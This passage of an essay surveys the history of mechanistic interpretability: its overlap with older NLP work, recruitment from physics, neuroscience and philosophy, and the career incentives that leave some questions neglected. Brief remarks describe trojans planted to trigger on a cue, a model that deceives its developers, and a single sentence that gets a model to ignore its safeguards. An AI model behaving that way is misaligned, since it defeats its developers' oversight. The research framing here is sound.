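| Method | Earlier work on language | Later mechanistic work |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | From 2016 | Probes for whether a statement is true, 2023 |
| Analysis of single units | From 2017 | Search for units and circuits, from 2021 |
| Sparse codes for representations | From 2018 | Sparse autoencoders, 2023 |
| Activation patching | From 2020 | Nanda's 2022 guide credits a paper from that year |

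NLP researchers had also learned how these methods can mislead. Some probes seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check, which is to give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Suppose a probe identifies nouns and verbs with 97% accuracy but learns the random labels with 95% accuracy. Most of its success could come from memorizing words, so the 97% score would be weak evidence that the model encodes parts of speech. A newcomer who had read only recent tutorials could easily omit this check.

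In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that one much-discussed paper left out about five years of relevant work, including better baselines. Another NLP researcher, Jacob Andreas, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". But some of the new findings went further. NLP researchers had described attention heads individually, whereas the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together. Mechanistic papers on attention also more often confirmed their findings by intervening in the model.

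Two interests of the older community, linguistics and automata theory, remained marginal in the new one. Linguists might ask whether a model represents the structure of a sentence or relies on nearby words. Automata theory studies idealized machines that read symbols one at a time and move between states. A machine with three states can check brackets nested up to two deep, using one state each for zero, one and two open brackets, but it has no state for a third. Similar reasoning can show which tasks a given type of network cannot do.

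Such results should interest anyone trying to decode a program, since they rule out some of the possibilities. Many people with computer science degrees have also studied automata, so the neglect of these results suggests that newcomers learned what was relevant from the community they joined as well as from their earlier education. When asked on a forum why the community paid so little attention to academic interpretability, one mechanistic researcher said that much of it focused too much on neat abstractions, such as syntax trees and formal grammars, and not enough on what happens inside the model. The researcher conceded that the real explanation might be chauvinism.

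Saphra and Wiegreffe are close to the older community. They assign papers to a community based on each author's background and contacts. Much of their evidence for the clash comes from social media posts, which show that NLP researchers were annoyed but not how often newcomers missed relevant work. Still, the dates of the earlier papers are easy to verify. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular and bringing it energy and opportunities.

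### Casper's blind spots and the replies

In early 2023, Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, made a similar complaint from inside the AI safety community. He had often heard people advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much. He and his colleagues had written a survey of methods for understanding networks. Of its 21 subsections, only one was about circuits, and only four drew substantially on work from the safety community. These counts do not show which topics matter most, but they suggest that newcomers were seeing a small part of the subject.

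Casper listed several lines of research that he thought the community had renamed or overlooked:

- **Program synthesis:** explaining a circuit requires someone to propose a program that matches it. Computer scientists have long studied how to generate programs automatically and know that it is very hard for large problems. Researchers had succeeded on small circuits because a person could guess the program.
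- **Entanglement:** machine learning researchers had used this word since about 2012 for representations that mix several concepts. The safety community wrote about "polysemanticity" and "superposition" with little reference to that literature.
- **Trojans:** these are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model, to appear only on a certain cue. Casper considered finding them almost the same technical problem as finding a model that deceives its developers.
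- **Interpretable design:** researchers can build or train a network so that it is easier to understand, but the safety community mostly analyzed finished ones.

The last point is surprising for a field with an engineering outlook. Knight responded to a confusing cell by simplifying it. If an engineering background alone determined people's choices, we would expect more attempts to simplify neural networks. There may be fewer partly because safety researchers want to understand the models that companies deploy, which outsiders cannot redesign.

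Several readers welcomed the critique. One added that Atticus Geiger and colleagues had spent years on a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully describes a network, and that the safety community had barely engaged with it while developing a related method. Others thought Casper had overstated his case. One doubted that circuits research requires program synthesis and noted that toy problems have often led to theories useful in the real world. Casper answered that toy work should at some point lead to competitive engineering, and that six years of circuits research had shown no clear trend toward this. Another reader argued that deception is a vaguer category than a trojan, because it depends on the model's reasoning and need not produce wildly different behavior. A third thought reinventing ideas was valuable in itself.

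Casper's argument about names is stronger than his claims that two problems are nearly identical, because it holds even if the problems differ in some respects. People who search for "superposition" will not find papers on "entanglement". Reinvention can teach a beginner a great deal, and a new name sometimes comes with a better formulation. But reinvention takes time, which is hard to justify for people who think little time remains.

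### Contact since 2025

The communities now share more authors and topics. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, lists Nanda, Casper and Geiger among its authors, along with Mor Geva, whose work on language models appeared at NLP conferences. It also cites Saphra and Wiegreffe's history. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who collaborates with Geiger, wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire organized. In his 2025 guide for beginners, Nanda still warns against spending months reading papers before writing code, but the overview of techniques he recommends is by NLP researchers.

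The change is clearest at BlackboxNLP. In the proceedings, *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025), the organizers list mechanistic interpretability first among their topics. One of the few papers chosen for a talk, co-written by Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic, presents a library for finding circuits made of features. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop's competition to locate circuits and causal variables in language models. Two years earlier, Belinkov had asked mechanistic researchers to submit to such venues. The workshop still included linguistics papers, on prepositional phrases, ambiguous plurals and Chinese classifiers.

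The mechanistic interpretability workshop and BlackboxNLP remain separate venues. More than 600 people attended the mechanistic workshop in 2025, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. It met again at ICML in 2026 and invited both unpublished work and papers already accepted elsewhere (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*). BlackboxNLP planned its 2026 meeting in Budapest, with a new track on whether interpretability results are reproducible.

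*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as before, and still defines the subject as reverse engineering. *Position* (2026) used a language model to classify papers and found that 108 of the 1,978 accepted at ACL in 2025 (5.5%) were on interpretability or explanation, compared with 2.8% at the main computer vision conference. A larger fraction of the ACL papers were mechanistic, although the mechanistic approach began with images.

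These figures show that NLP venues publish mechanistic work, but not whether the researchers doing it read the older literature. Part of the increase may also come from NLP researchers using the new name for work they already did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review written for AI safety, is a better sign that mechanistic researchers read the older work, since it presents probes and other NLP methods as possible substitutes for mechanistic analysis.

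There seems to be no published count of citations between the two communities. The nearest measurement is of a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. A similar study could compare how many papers by MATS fellows and by NLP doctoral students on the same method, such as activation patching, cite the work from 2020. If the gap narrowed between 2023 and 2026, newcomers would probably be reading more widely. The study should leave out papers with senior NLP co-authors, who might have added the references.

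## Recruiting physicists, neuroscientists and philosophers

If earlier training influences which questions researchers ask, a field could widen its agenda by recruiting people with different training. The best-documented attempt in AI safety is Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), a fellowship for people who study such behavior. The organization that runs it now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt.

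### Starting from the fellow's own subject

The first round, in summer 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. PIBBSS counted roughly five philosophers, four physicists or complex-systems researchers, four neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, and three biologists. The rest came from economics, chemistry and computational social science. The fellows read about AI risk for six weeks and then did research for twelve.

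MATS asks applicants to choose among its mentors' existing agendas, whereas PIBBSS starts with what the applicant knows. For its winter 2026–27 round in Cape Town, PIBBSS is looking mainly for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers and tells them they don't need a project in mind. It develops one with them during the interviews and finds them a mentor. Many of these researchers would have lost points under the 2026 MATS formula because their work is far from AI.

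In the 2023 round, which had 18 fellows and 11 mentors, a handful of fellows pursued their own ideas without a mentor. The organizers, Nora and Dusan, thought this worked well, according to their review, *Retrospective*. This arrangement lets fellows work on topics that no mentor offers, but it suits only those who can already work independently.

PIBBSS is probably more likely to change a fellow's career than a program whose applicants have already practiced interpretability. The organizers believed that the first round made a significant difference to 12 of the 20 fellows, many of whom had known little about alignment. They had no comparison group, but people with no earlier contact with a field are less likely to enter it without such a program.

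The fellows' research has been uneven. In 2022, the organizers saw interesting progress from six to ten fellows but complained that too little of it reached other researchers, perhaps because academics tend to hold back results until they have a full paper. Fellows also had trouble connecting their subjects to current machine learning. Only about two of the 18 projects in 2023 dealt mainly with interpretability, while others covered subjects such as tort law, decision theory and the collective behavior of army ants.

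PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2024 round describes more experienced fellows and more work on current models. One mentor called a fellow's result "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". But PIBBSS said it needed a better balance of research directions, which it considered its usual strength. The fellows' work seems to have become more useful to the field partly because it moved closer to what the field was already doing.

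### Physics: laws that many networks share

A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Researchers who take the same approach to AI look for overall quantities that follow the same law across many networks, while circuit researchers mostly try to find which parts of a particular network produce a particular answer.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) collects results of this kind. The most familiar are scaling laws, which relate a model's size, training data and computing power to its *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by about the same factor. If the first increase takes the loss from 4 to 3.4, a factor of 0.85, the second should take it to 0.85 × 3.4 = 2.89.

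A less familiar law concerns *sharpness*, which is how strongly the loss curves in the most curved direction around the current weights. Take a single weight *x* with loss ½*sx*², where *s* is the sharpness. The slope is *sx*, and each training step moves the weight against the slope by *η* times that amount, where *η* is the learning rate:

new *x* = *x* − *ηsx* = (1 − *ηs*)*x*

With *η* = 0.1 and *s* = 15, each step multiplies *x* by −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum at zero but ends up closer to it. With *s* = 25, each step multiplies *x* by −1.5, so the weight moves farther away each time. The threshold is *s* = 2/*η*, which here is 20.

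In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness of several kinds of network rises to roughly this border, 2/*η*, and then hovers there while the loss keeps falling. Later work explained that it hovers because the weights start to swing back and forth, which pushes the network toward flatter regions and lowers the sharpness again. The result applies most directly to training that uses the whole dataset at every step, which would be impractical for a large language model.

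Neither law shows what a model represents or why it gave an answer. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will be too low-level for questions of meaning. They hope it can test assumptions that interpretability researchers make, for example that each feature is active on only a small fraction of inputs. Researchers had found both laws before the first PIBBSS fellowship, so the fellowship can at most have brought this kind of question to alignment.

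PrincInt has since built a research program around statistical physics, which explains how systems with very many parts behave by studying the statistics of those parts. PrincInt hired researchers to try out possible directions, held two workshops on statistical physics and AI, and opened a research division, described in *Introducing PIRAMID*. One team works on theory, one on interpretability tools and one on artificial datasets.

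Nobody knows the true features of ordinary text, so researchers can't check whether sparse autoencoders and similar methods find the right ones. The team addresses this by generating datasets using *percolation*, a model from physics in which random links join points into clusters. At a critical density of links, clusters of every size appear, and the team uses them to give the data a hierarchy that it knows exactly. Researchers can then train a network on the data and check whether a tool recovers what the network learned about the hierarchy, though a tool that passes this test could still do badly on English text. The team has produced two papers and some code, and hopes to have a public benchmark within a year.

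### Timaeus: how structure forms during training

Timaeus began this kind of research in October 2023. Its head of research, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics for this work. The group relies on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory deals with points where a model can change internally without changing its behavior, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI* explains.

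The theory measures how much of this freedom a solution has. Suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and consider all the settings with a loss below a small number *ε*. If the loss is *a*² + *b*², these settings fill a circle with area π*ε*, so making *ε* 100 times smaller also makes the area 100 times smaller. If the loss is just *a*², so that *b* makes no difference, the settings fill a strip of width 2√*ε*, and the same change makes the area only 10 times smaller.

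In general, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε*^*λ*. The exponent *λ*, called the *local learning coefficient*, is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. A lower value means a simpler solution, because the data constrain the weights less.

Other researchers had followed networks through training, as in the study of modular addition, but they usually knew which behavior to look for. Changes in *λ* can reveal a new stage before anyone knows what the network is learning. In 2024, Jesse Hoogland, George Wang, Murfet and colleagues found that in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions, develops in distinct stages.

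A refined version of the coefficient measures parts of a network separately. In *38.2*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Hoogland told Filan (2024) how it had helped the group find a new circuit, which handles *multigrams*, or common patterns of several words. The discovery is a good example of mathematics from outside the field contributing to ordinary circuit research.

It is less clear how closely the theory describes real training. It assumes an ideal statistical learner, while developers train networks in small steps meant to reduce error. Guillaume Corlouer, a 2023 PIBBSS fellow, compared the two in models with one or two weights. They agreed when training moved from an ordinary region to a singular one, but seemed to conflict when training got stuck in a singular region.

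In its first progress report, Timaeus said that one of its main uncertainties was whether the theory would be useful for realistic models. A year later, it reported that it had verified key predictions and applied its methods to models with billions of parameters. A commenter on the group's founding announcement pointed out that people often say "phase transition" when they have only seen an S-shaped loss curve, which does not show that anything in the mechanism changed abruptly.

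### Neuroscience and cognitive science: the level of explanation

Cognitive scientists often ask what kind of explanation a researcher is after. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) borrow three levels of explanation from the vision researcher David Marr: what a system computes, what representations and algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts or software carry this out.

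For the network that adds numbers on a 113-hour clock, the first level is the addition itself. The second is the algorithm, which turns the numbers into angles and combines their sines and cosines. The third is the particular units and weights that carry out the algorithm. A diagram of the components that matter can show the third level without showing the second, and two networks can match at the first level while using different algorithms.

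Neuroscientists have also long argued about how much one cell can explain. One extreme view is that a person has a "grandmother cell", which fires only when they see or think of their grandmother. The alternative is that many cells represent her together. Units in a language model can also represent something together. Suppose two units have values of (3, 1), (5, 3) and (7, 5) for three past-tense sentences, and (1, 3), (3, 5) and (5, 7) for three present-tense sentences. Each unit takes the values 3 and 5 in both tenses, so the tense can't be reliably identified from either unit alone. But the first value minus the second is always 2 for the past tense and −2 for the present.

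Interpretability already uses one important idea from neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to rebuild patches of natural photographs from as few active elements as possible. The elements came to respond to edges at particular angles, much like cells in the visual cortex. Sparse autoencoders, one of interpretability's main tools, use the same principle. But the idea had been available to machine learning researchers for decades, so they could use it without recruiting neuroscientists.

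Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher and 2024 PIBBSS fellow, studied which autoencoder features are active at the same time. If two features were independent and each active on 1% of words, both would be active on about 100 words in a million. Clarke found that features are not independent, and that the distribution of how often they occur together has a heavy tail, with some combinations far more common than others. Interpreting features one at a time may therefore miss what they represent together.

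One fellow from the 2023 round told the organizers that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might not translate into anything useful. The fellow still thought the geometry of whole populations of neurons was worth studying alongside mechanistic interpretability. Researchers can also borrow ideas from cognitive science without leaving their own field, as Davies and Khakzar, who work in computer science and engineering departments, have done.

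### Philosophy: what counts as a representation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" to mean both a direction in a model's activations and something in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the direction the *vehicle* of a representation and the thing in the world its *content*. Researchers could study which contents a model represents separately from how it encodes them.

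This leaves the question of when a vehicle has a particular content. A tree's rings carry information about past rainfall, but the tree does not use that information. Similarly, a model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations.

In 2023, two groups reported that probes could tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. One group described this as extracting the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested the probes and found that they generalized poorly, for example to sentences containing "not". They also argued that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behavior in a suitable way. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets to address the poor generalization. To address the argument about behavior, they changed the activations and checked whether the model's answers changed accordingly.

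Philosophers have also influenced work on *introspection*, a model's ability to report on its own states. A model could describe itself correctly by drawing on what it has read about similar models. Robert Long proposed ways to control for this and then worked with machine learning researchers on an experiment. They tested whether a model could predict its own behavior better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. This is a much harder test than checking whether the model's statements about itself are accurate.

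Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one correct set of parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the true level, and the best way to divide a network may likewise depend on what someone wants to predict or change. If a small autoencoder finds a single feature for dogs and a larger one finds a separate feature for each breed, interpretability researchers often take this as a sign that they have not found the true features. Choosing a division to suit the purpose is a helpful approach, as long as researchers still reject divisions that predict nothing.

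### The dispute over metaphors and slow returns

Raphael (2025) makes the general case for physicists in *Interpretability through two lenses*. Raphael compares circuit research to biology, which often celebrates complexity, and notes that autoencoders add millions of features to a model that was already hard to understand. Physicists would instead look for something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models. As early evidence, Raphael points to signs that different networks arrive at similar representations. Simon and colleagues also cite such findings, but warn that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

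A commenter objected that a quantity averaged over millions of weights could miss the failures that matter. For example, a model's overall statistics may look normal even if one rhyming sentence can get it to ignore its safeguards. Raphael answered that the second law was only an illustration of a guiding principle and that circuits remain valuable. The objection is strong against using such laws to monitor a deployed model, but weaker against using them to understand training. Delbrück never found the new laws of physics he hoped to discover by studying phages, but the phage group's experimental standards lasted.

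Physicists tend to start with small, simple networks, which raises doubts about whether their results apply to large ones. Liu (2026), in *What's the difference*, replies that an effect in a small network may grow, shrink or turn into something else in a large one. Critics expect effects to shrink, while Liu is betting on the other two outcomes and thinks only experiments can settle the question. Some theory has already been shown to apply to large networks. Simon and colleagues describe a method that lets developers choose training settings on a small model and reuse them on a much larger one.

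Physicists also bring their discipline's standards and inherited assumptions. Physicists working on this program have warned that theorists tend to overvalue simplicity, which may not suit messy web data, and that a young field should not commit too early to one discipline's idea of good science. At a workshop in April 2026, PrincInt found that participants from physics, mathematics, neuroscience and machine learning had different vocabularies and expectations. Many academics knew only part of what AI safety research covers, and several discussion sessions turned into seminars.

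The most serious objection is that theory takes time. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) argues that steam engines caused disasters until people understood them scientifically, and that AI needs a similar science. But Simon and colleagues use the same example to show that technology often comes before theory. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years has to hope that theory develops much faster for AI than it did for steam engines.

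### New groups beside the old ones

So far, the recruits have influenced the field mainly by forming new groups, which have become much better funded. According to Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.6 million for Timaeus in January 2025. In June 2026, the leaders of Timaeus and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute launched Resolution, a nonprofit that hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

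The next month, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the same funder, by then called Coefficient Giving. $52 million of this depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The grant is more than twice Thomas-Walters's minimum estimate of what funders had spent on all AI safety talent programs.

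Not all of this money goes to interpretability or to people from other disciplines. Resolution also plans to work on game theory, automating alignment research and how people can supervise advanced AI. Its research directors will report to Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK AI Security Institute and previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Resolution admits that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their leading models. It does not plan to hire people who still need much mentoring, so its growth may do little for newcomers.

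PIBBSS is small compared with the routes into the established agenda. It takes about 20 people per round, around 1% of the fellows that Żurek expected research programs to produce in 2026. PrincInt reports more than 73 alumni but does not say how many work on interpretability. A program that recruited at the level of a physics postdoc, as Wentworth suggests, would have to be much larger to change the field's overall makeup.

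PrincInt's physics division describes its work as a foundation for "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a network fully. Among the largest laboratories, Google DeepMind's team gave up that goal in 2025, and Anthropic's has since turned to more immediate safety problems. The physicists may therefore be continuing an older agenda as well as adding new questions to it. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* also defends the goal of full understanding, citing recent circuit research.

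The groups have some contact with the rest of the field. The speakers at PrincInt's April workshop included Belinkov, who has co-organized BlackboxNLP, and Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician who had been a PIBBSS fellow two years earlier. Ninell Oldenburg, a PIBBSS fellow in 2023, later co-wrote the case for philosophy with Williams.

Other physicists joined mainstream interpretability without a special program. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and Liu co-wrote the study that found different algorithms for modular addition. In both papers, they worked on questions circuit researchers were already asking, so adding physicists to a field does not by itself shift its research toward physicists' questions.

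No one seems to have published a count of how often mechanistic papers cite any of this work. Williams and colleagues say that interpretability researchers who engage with philosophy are still a minority, though philosophers increasingly read interpretability research. The work on belief probes is an exception, probably because Levinstein and Herrmann ran the probes themselves and showed where they failed. Interpretability researchers could respond by improving their experiments without first accepting a philosophical theory of belief.

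## Career rewards: which questions are left out

A newcomer who brings a new question to interpretability from physics or programming still needs a job when the fellowship ends. Employers and funders can't know what a newcomer will do in five years, so they look at what the person has already produced. This is a reasonable way to choose people, but it gives newcomers a reason to avoid questions that may not lead to a paper before they need a job. If most newcomers avoid such questions, some will get little attention even though nobody has decided they don't matter.

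### A safe project and a risky one

Suppose a fellow has three months, no publications and a choice of two projects. The safe one applies a known method to a new model and has an 80% chance of producing a paper. The risky one takes on a question nobody knows how to approach and has a 20% chance of success, but success would be worth ten times as much to the field as a safe paper. If a safe paper is worth 1, the expected value to the field is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the safe project and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the risky one.

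The fellow's own prospects look different. Say the chance of a research job is 20% without a paper, 60% with an ordinary paper and 100% with a breakthrough:

safe project: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

risky project: 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20% = 36%

The risky project is the worse career choice. A breakthrough can be worth ten or a hundred times as much to the field as an ordinary paper, but the most it can do for a fellow's job prospects is guarantee a job. A fellow who cares only about the field might still choose the safe project, because without a job they could do little for the field later.

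The answer also depends on how employers treat failure. If a careful account of a failed project raised the chance of a job from 20% to 50%, the safe project would give a 58% chance and the risky one 60%. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate how credit for failures can change which project gives the better chance of a job, even if the odds of success stay the same.

Wentworth argued that people who work on hard problems tend to leave the field. The people in this example never choose the hard problem, so they don't have to leave.

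### What fellows need to show

At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, Rocket and colleagues found that over 60% of MATS fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. Fellows reported fewer obstacles overall than at the start, and had less trouble finding mentors and collaborators. Their mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, but that only 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team.

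The survey does not show that anyone changed topic because they were worried about publications. A fellow can have that worry and still work on the question they consider most important.

Mentors have continued to emphasize finished work. In his 2025 guide for beginners, Neel Nanda says that public research output "is your best credential" for getting a job, a doctoral place or a mentor. He adds that it doesn't matter whether the work comes from a prestigious university or an unknown independent researcher. This makes the field more open to outsiders, but it also means they need work to show. Besides papers in top journals, Nanda recommends workshop papers, preprints and, for a start, blog posts.

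Conmy stresses fast execution, and Resolution avoids hiring people who need much mentoring. Neither asked for safe topics in 2026, but someone who has spent three months on a hard question without results will struggle to show either speed or independence.

A fellow has about ten weeks at MATS, or four months at Anthropic, to choose a question, run the experiments and write up the results. That leaves little time to start over if the first attempt fails.

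Extensions narrow the gap in job prospects between risky and safe projects. In the example above, suppose a fellow could make two independent attempts at risky projects. The chance of at least one breakthrough would be 1 − 0.8² = 36%, and the chance of a job would rise from 36% with one attempt to about 49% with two. Two attempts at safe projects would give about a 58% chance of a job, if a second paper didn't improve the fellow's prospects, so the gap would shrink from 16 percentage points to under 10.

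Mentors of the winter 2023–24 fellows rated the case for continuing to support them at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and most of the fellows who applied for an extension got one. But fellows choose their first project before they know whether they will get an extension, and their application will probably look stronger if that project has gone well.

### Why biologists keep studying the same genes

Biology provides better data on neglected questions because the list of possible subjects is known. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and about 5% of them account for half of the publications on these genes.

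Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, combined 36 data sources to find out why some genes receive little study. They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, such as its length and how active it is in the liver. They then trained a statistical model on 90% of the 12,948 genes with complete data and used it to predict the number of papers on each of the rest. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relation.

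Just 15 of the features predicted the numbers almost as well. Biologists had already suspected that all 15 affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. One is the share of tissues in which the gene is detectably active.

Past research also strongly influenced which genes scientists studied. The 16% of genes already reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. When the model also included the number of papers on related genes in other species, such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87.

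Medical importance explained less of the variation in funding between genes. The model could predict how much the NIH spent on each gene with a correlation of 0.70. Adding over 3,000 features about links to disease raised the correlation only to 0.73, and using those features alone gave a correlation of 0.43. One gene, *C1orf106*, had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but no one had followed this up until shortly before the study.

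Stoeger and colleagues also divided genes into fifths by how much attention each had received in previous years, then compared the careers of junior scientists who worked on them. Those who worked on the least-studied fifth were less likely to go on to lead their own research groups. Those who worked on the middle fifth did almost as well as those who worked on the most popular genes. The career risk therefore seems to come from choosing an almost unknown subject rather than just a less popular one.

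This comparison does not prove that studying obscure genes harmed careers. Scientists who studied them may have trained in less prominent laboratories or been less interested in leading a group. The study also counted people as group leaders only once they had been last author on at least two papers, and such papers may take longer when there is little earlier work to build on. Even if the career risk is real, junior scientists may have avoided these genes for other reasons. Stoeger and colleagues list several, including a shortage of ready-made reagents, limited existing knowledge and the way scientists are trained.

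By 2018, a lack of data was no longer enough to explain why some genes were neglected. About 27% of genes had never received the equivalent of one full publication, but data that could help plan an experiment already existed for 83% of these. NIH grants for exploratory research, innovation and training did not solve the problem either, since the papers they supported were about as concentrated on popular genes as other papers.

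A follow-up study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024), looked for the stage at which researchers drop the neglected genes. Little-studied genes often appear among the notable results of experiments that measure thousands of genes at once. Researchers shift toward familiar genes when they summarize their findings and write the paper, and later studies do not reverse the shift. Career pressure could contribute, because a familiar gene makes it easier to convince reviewers that a result matters. But it also makes the result easier to explain, which is a legitimate reason to highlight it.

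Interpretability researchers make a similar choice when they decide which of a sparse autoencoder's thousands of features to write about. A feature with an obvious meaning makes a better example than one that nobody understands, even if the second affects the model's behavior more.

### The cost of changing subjects

Moving to a neglected question may itself put a researcher at a disadvantage if the question is far from their earlier work. In 2025, Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that papers and patents tend to have less impact the further their authors move from their previous work, an effect they called the *pivot penalty*.

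They measured a move by comparing the journals that a new paper cites with those the researcher cited over the previous three years. They listed the number of citations to each journal in both sets, then subtracted the cosine of the angle between the two lists from 1. The result, called the pivot, is 0 if the mix of journals is the same and 1 if the lists have no journal in common. Suppose a researcher used to cite only journal A, and a new paper cites A three times and B four times. The cosine is 3/√(3² + 4²) = 0.6, so the pivot is 0.4.

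About 7% of papers with the smallest pivots were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those with the largest pivots. The penalty for larger pivots also appeared when outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, drew researchers into new areas, so it is unlikely to come only from struggling researchers looking for something new.

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer praised the data and broad applicability of an earlier version of the study. But the reviewer thought the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the result, and that the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. Some moves do succeed. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders who entered a subfield after its leading scientist died often wrote highly cited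 papers.

Newcomers may be at a disadvantage even before they publish anything. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their previous degree. The researchers measured how far apart the two subjects were by comparing the text of published abstracts. After they allowed for grades, test scores and other differences, the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. This effect is small, similar to that of a grade average 0.06 points lower.

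A recommendation from someone in the new field appeared to remove about three quarters of the penalty, although in the main analysis this result could have been due to chance. References from inside the field seem to help at MATS too.

Among students who enrolled, those who had made an average-sized change graduated at a rate about 11% lower than other students at any given time. They published about as much and received about as many citations, but were no more likely to reach the top 20% on either measure. So there is no sign that outsiders make up for a slower start with exceptional work, but admitting them doesn't seem to reduce the field's published output.

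These studies help explain why few established scientists move into interpretability, but they are less informative about which questions people choose once they are in the field. Someone with no papers has no earlier work there to abandon, so in this respect a neglected topic puts them at no greater disadvantage than a popular one. Changing topics becomes a disadvantage only after the first few papers, and the disadvantage may be small, since someone who moves from autoencoders to the study of training will still cite many of the same sources.

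### Four neglected questions

Interpretability researchers largely agree that their field neglects important questions. The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* names several, including how weights produce activations, how mechanisms work over several steps, how they change during training, and whether findings apply to other kinds of network. It also asks for more comparisons with simple methods. Its authors include specialists in several of these subjects, who have some incentive to call them neglected, but many of the gaps are easy to confirm from the field's published work.

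**How weights produce activations.** Most methods, including sparse autoencoders, describe a network's activations but provide little information about the weights that compute them. Take a unit with weights 3 and −4 that outputs zero whenever its total is negative. If a researcher records it only on texts where the second input is 0, it will seem to depend on the first input alone. The weight of −4 shows that a large enough second input would switch it off. Weights can therefore show what a model would do in untested situations, which is what safety researchers most want to know.

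Difficulty explains this gap better than lack of access does, since anyone can download the weights of a public model. In Gemma 2 9B, a full set of weights from one layer's activations to another's would have nearly 13 million entries, most of which would mean little individually because features overlap. *Zoom In* did read weights directly, but in an image network where many units had a clear meaning. Career pressure probably contributes too, since a fellow can't count on an undeveloped method to give results in ten weeks. Even so, Nanda's guide, which advises against minor improvements to autoencoders, makes an exception for substantially different approaches, including one that breaks down a model's weights.

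**Reasoning over many steps.** A language model runs its whole network once for every word or piece of a word it writes. Circuit research usually explains a single run, such as the one that produces "Mary" at the end of a sentence. But a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and an early idea can determine what it does much later. In September 2025, Nanda wrote that all the leading models were now reasoning models, that many existing methods needed rethinking as a result, and that the field was neglecting the subject.

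One new approach is to cut off a model's written reasoning partway through and have the model finish it many times. If the model reaches answer A in 30 of 100 attempts when the cut comes just before a certain sentence, and in 80 of 100 when it comes just after, that sentence probably had a large influence on the answer. This experiment requires only the model's text, so it does not reveal which internal mechanism made the difference.

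Timing explains this gap better than career rewards do. Reasoning models were still new when the review appeared, and researchers had built their tools for single predictions. Once prominent mentors took an interest, newcomers followed quickly, as the MATS posters and ARENA exercises on written reasoning show. How internal mechanisms work across many steps is the harder part of the question, and it may remain neglected for longer because it has no experiment as simple as those on written reasoning.

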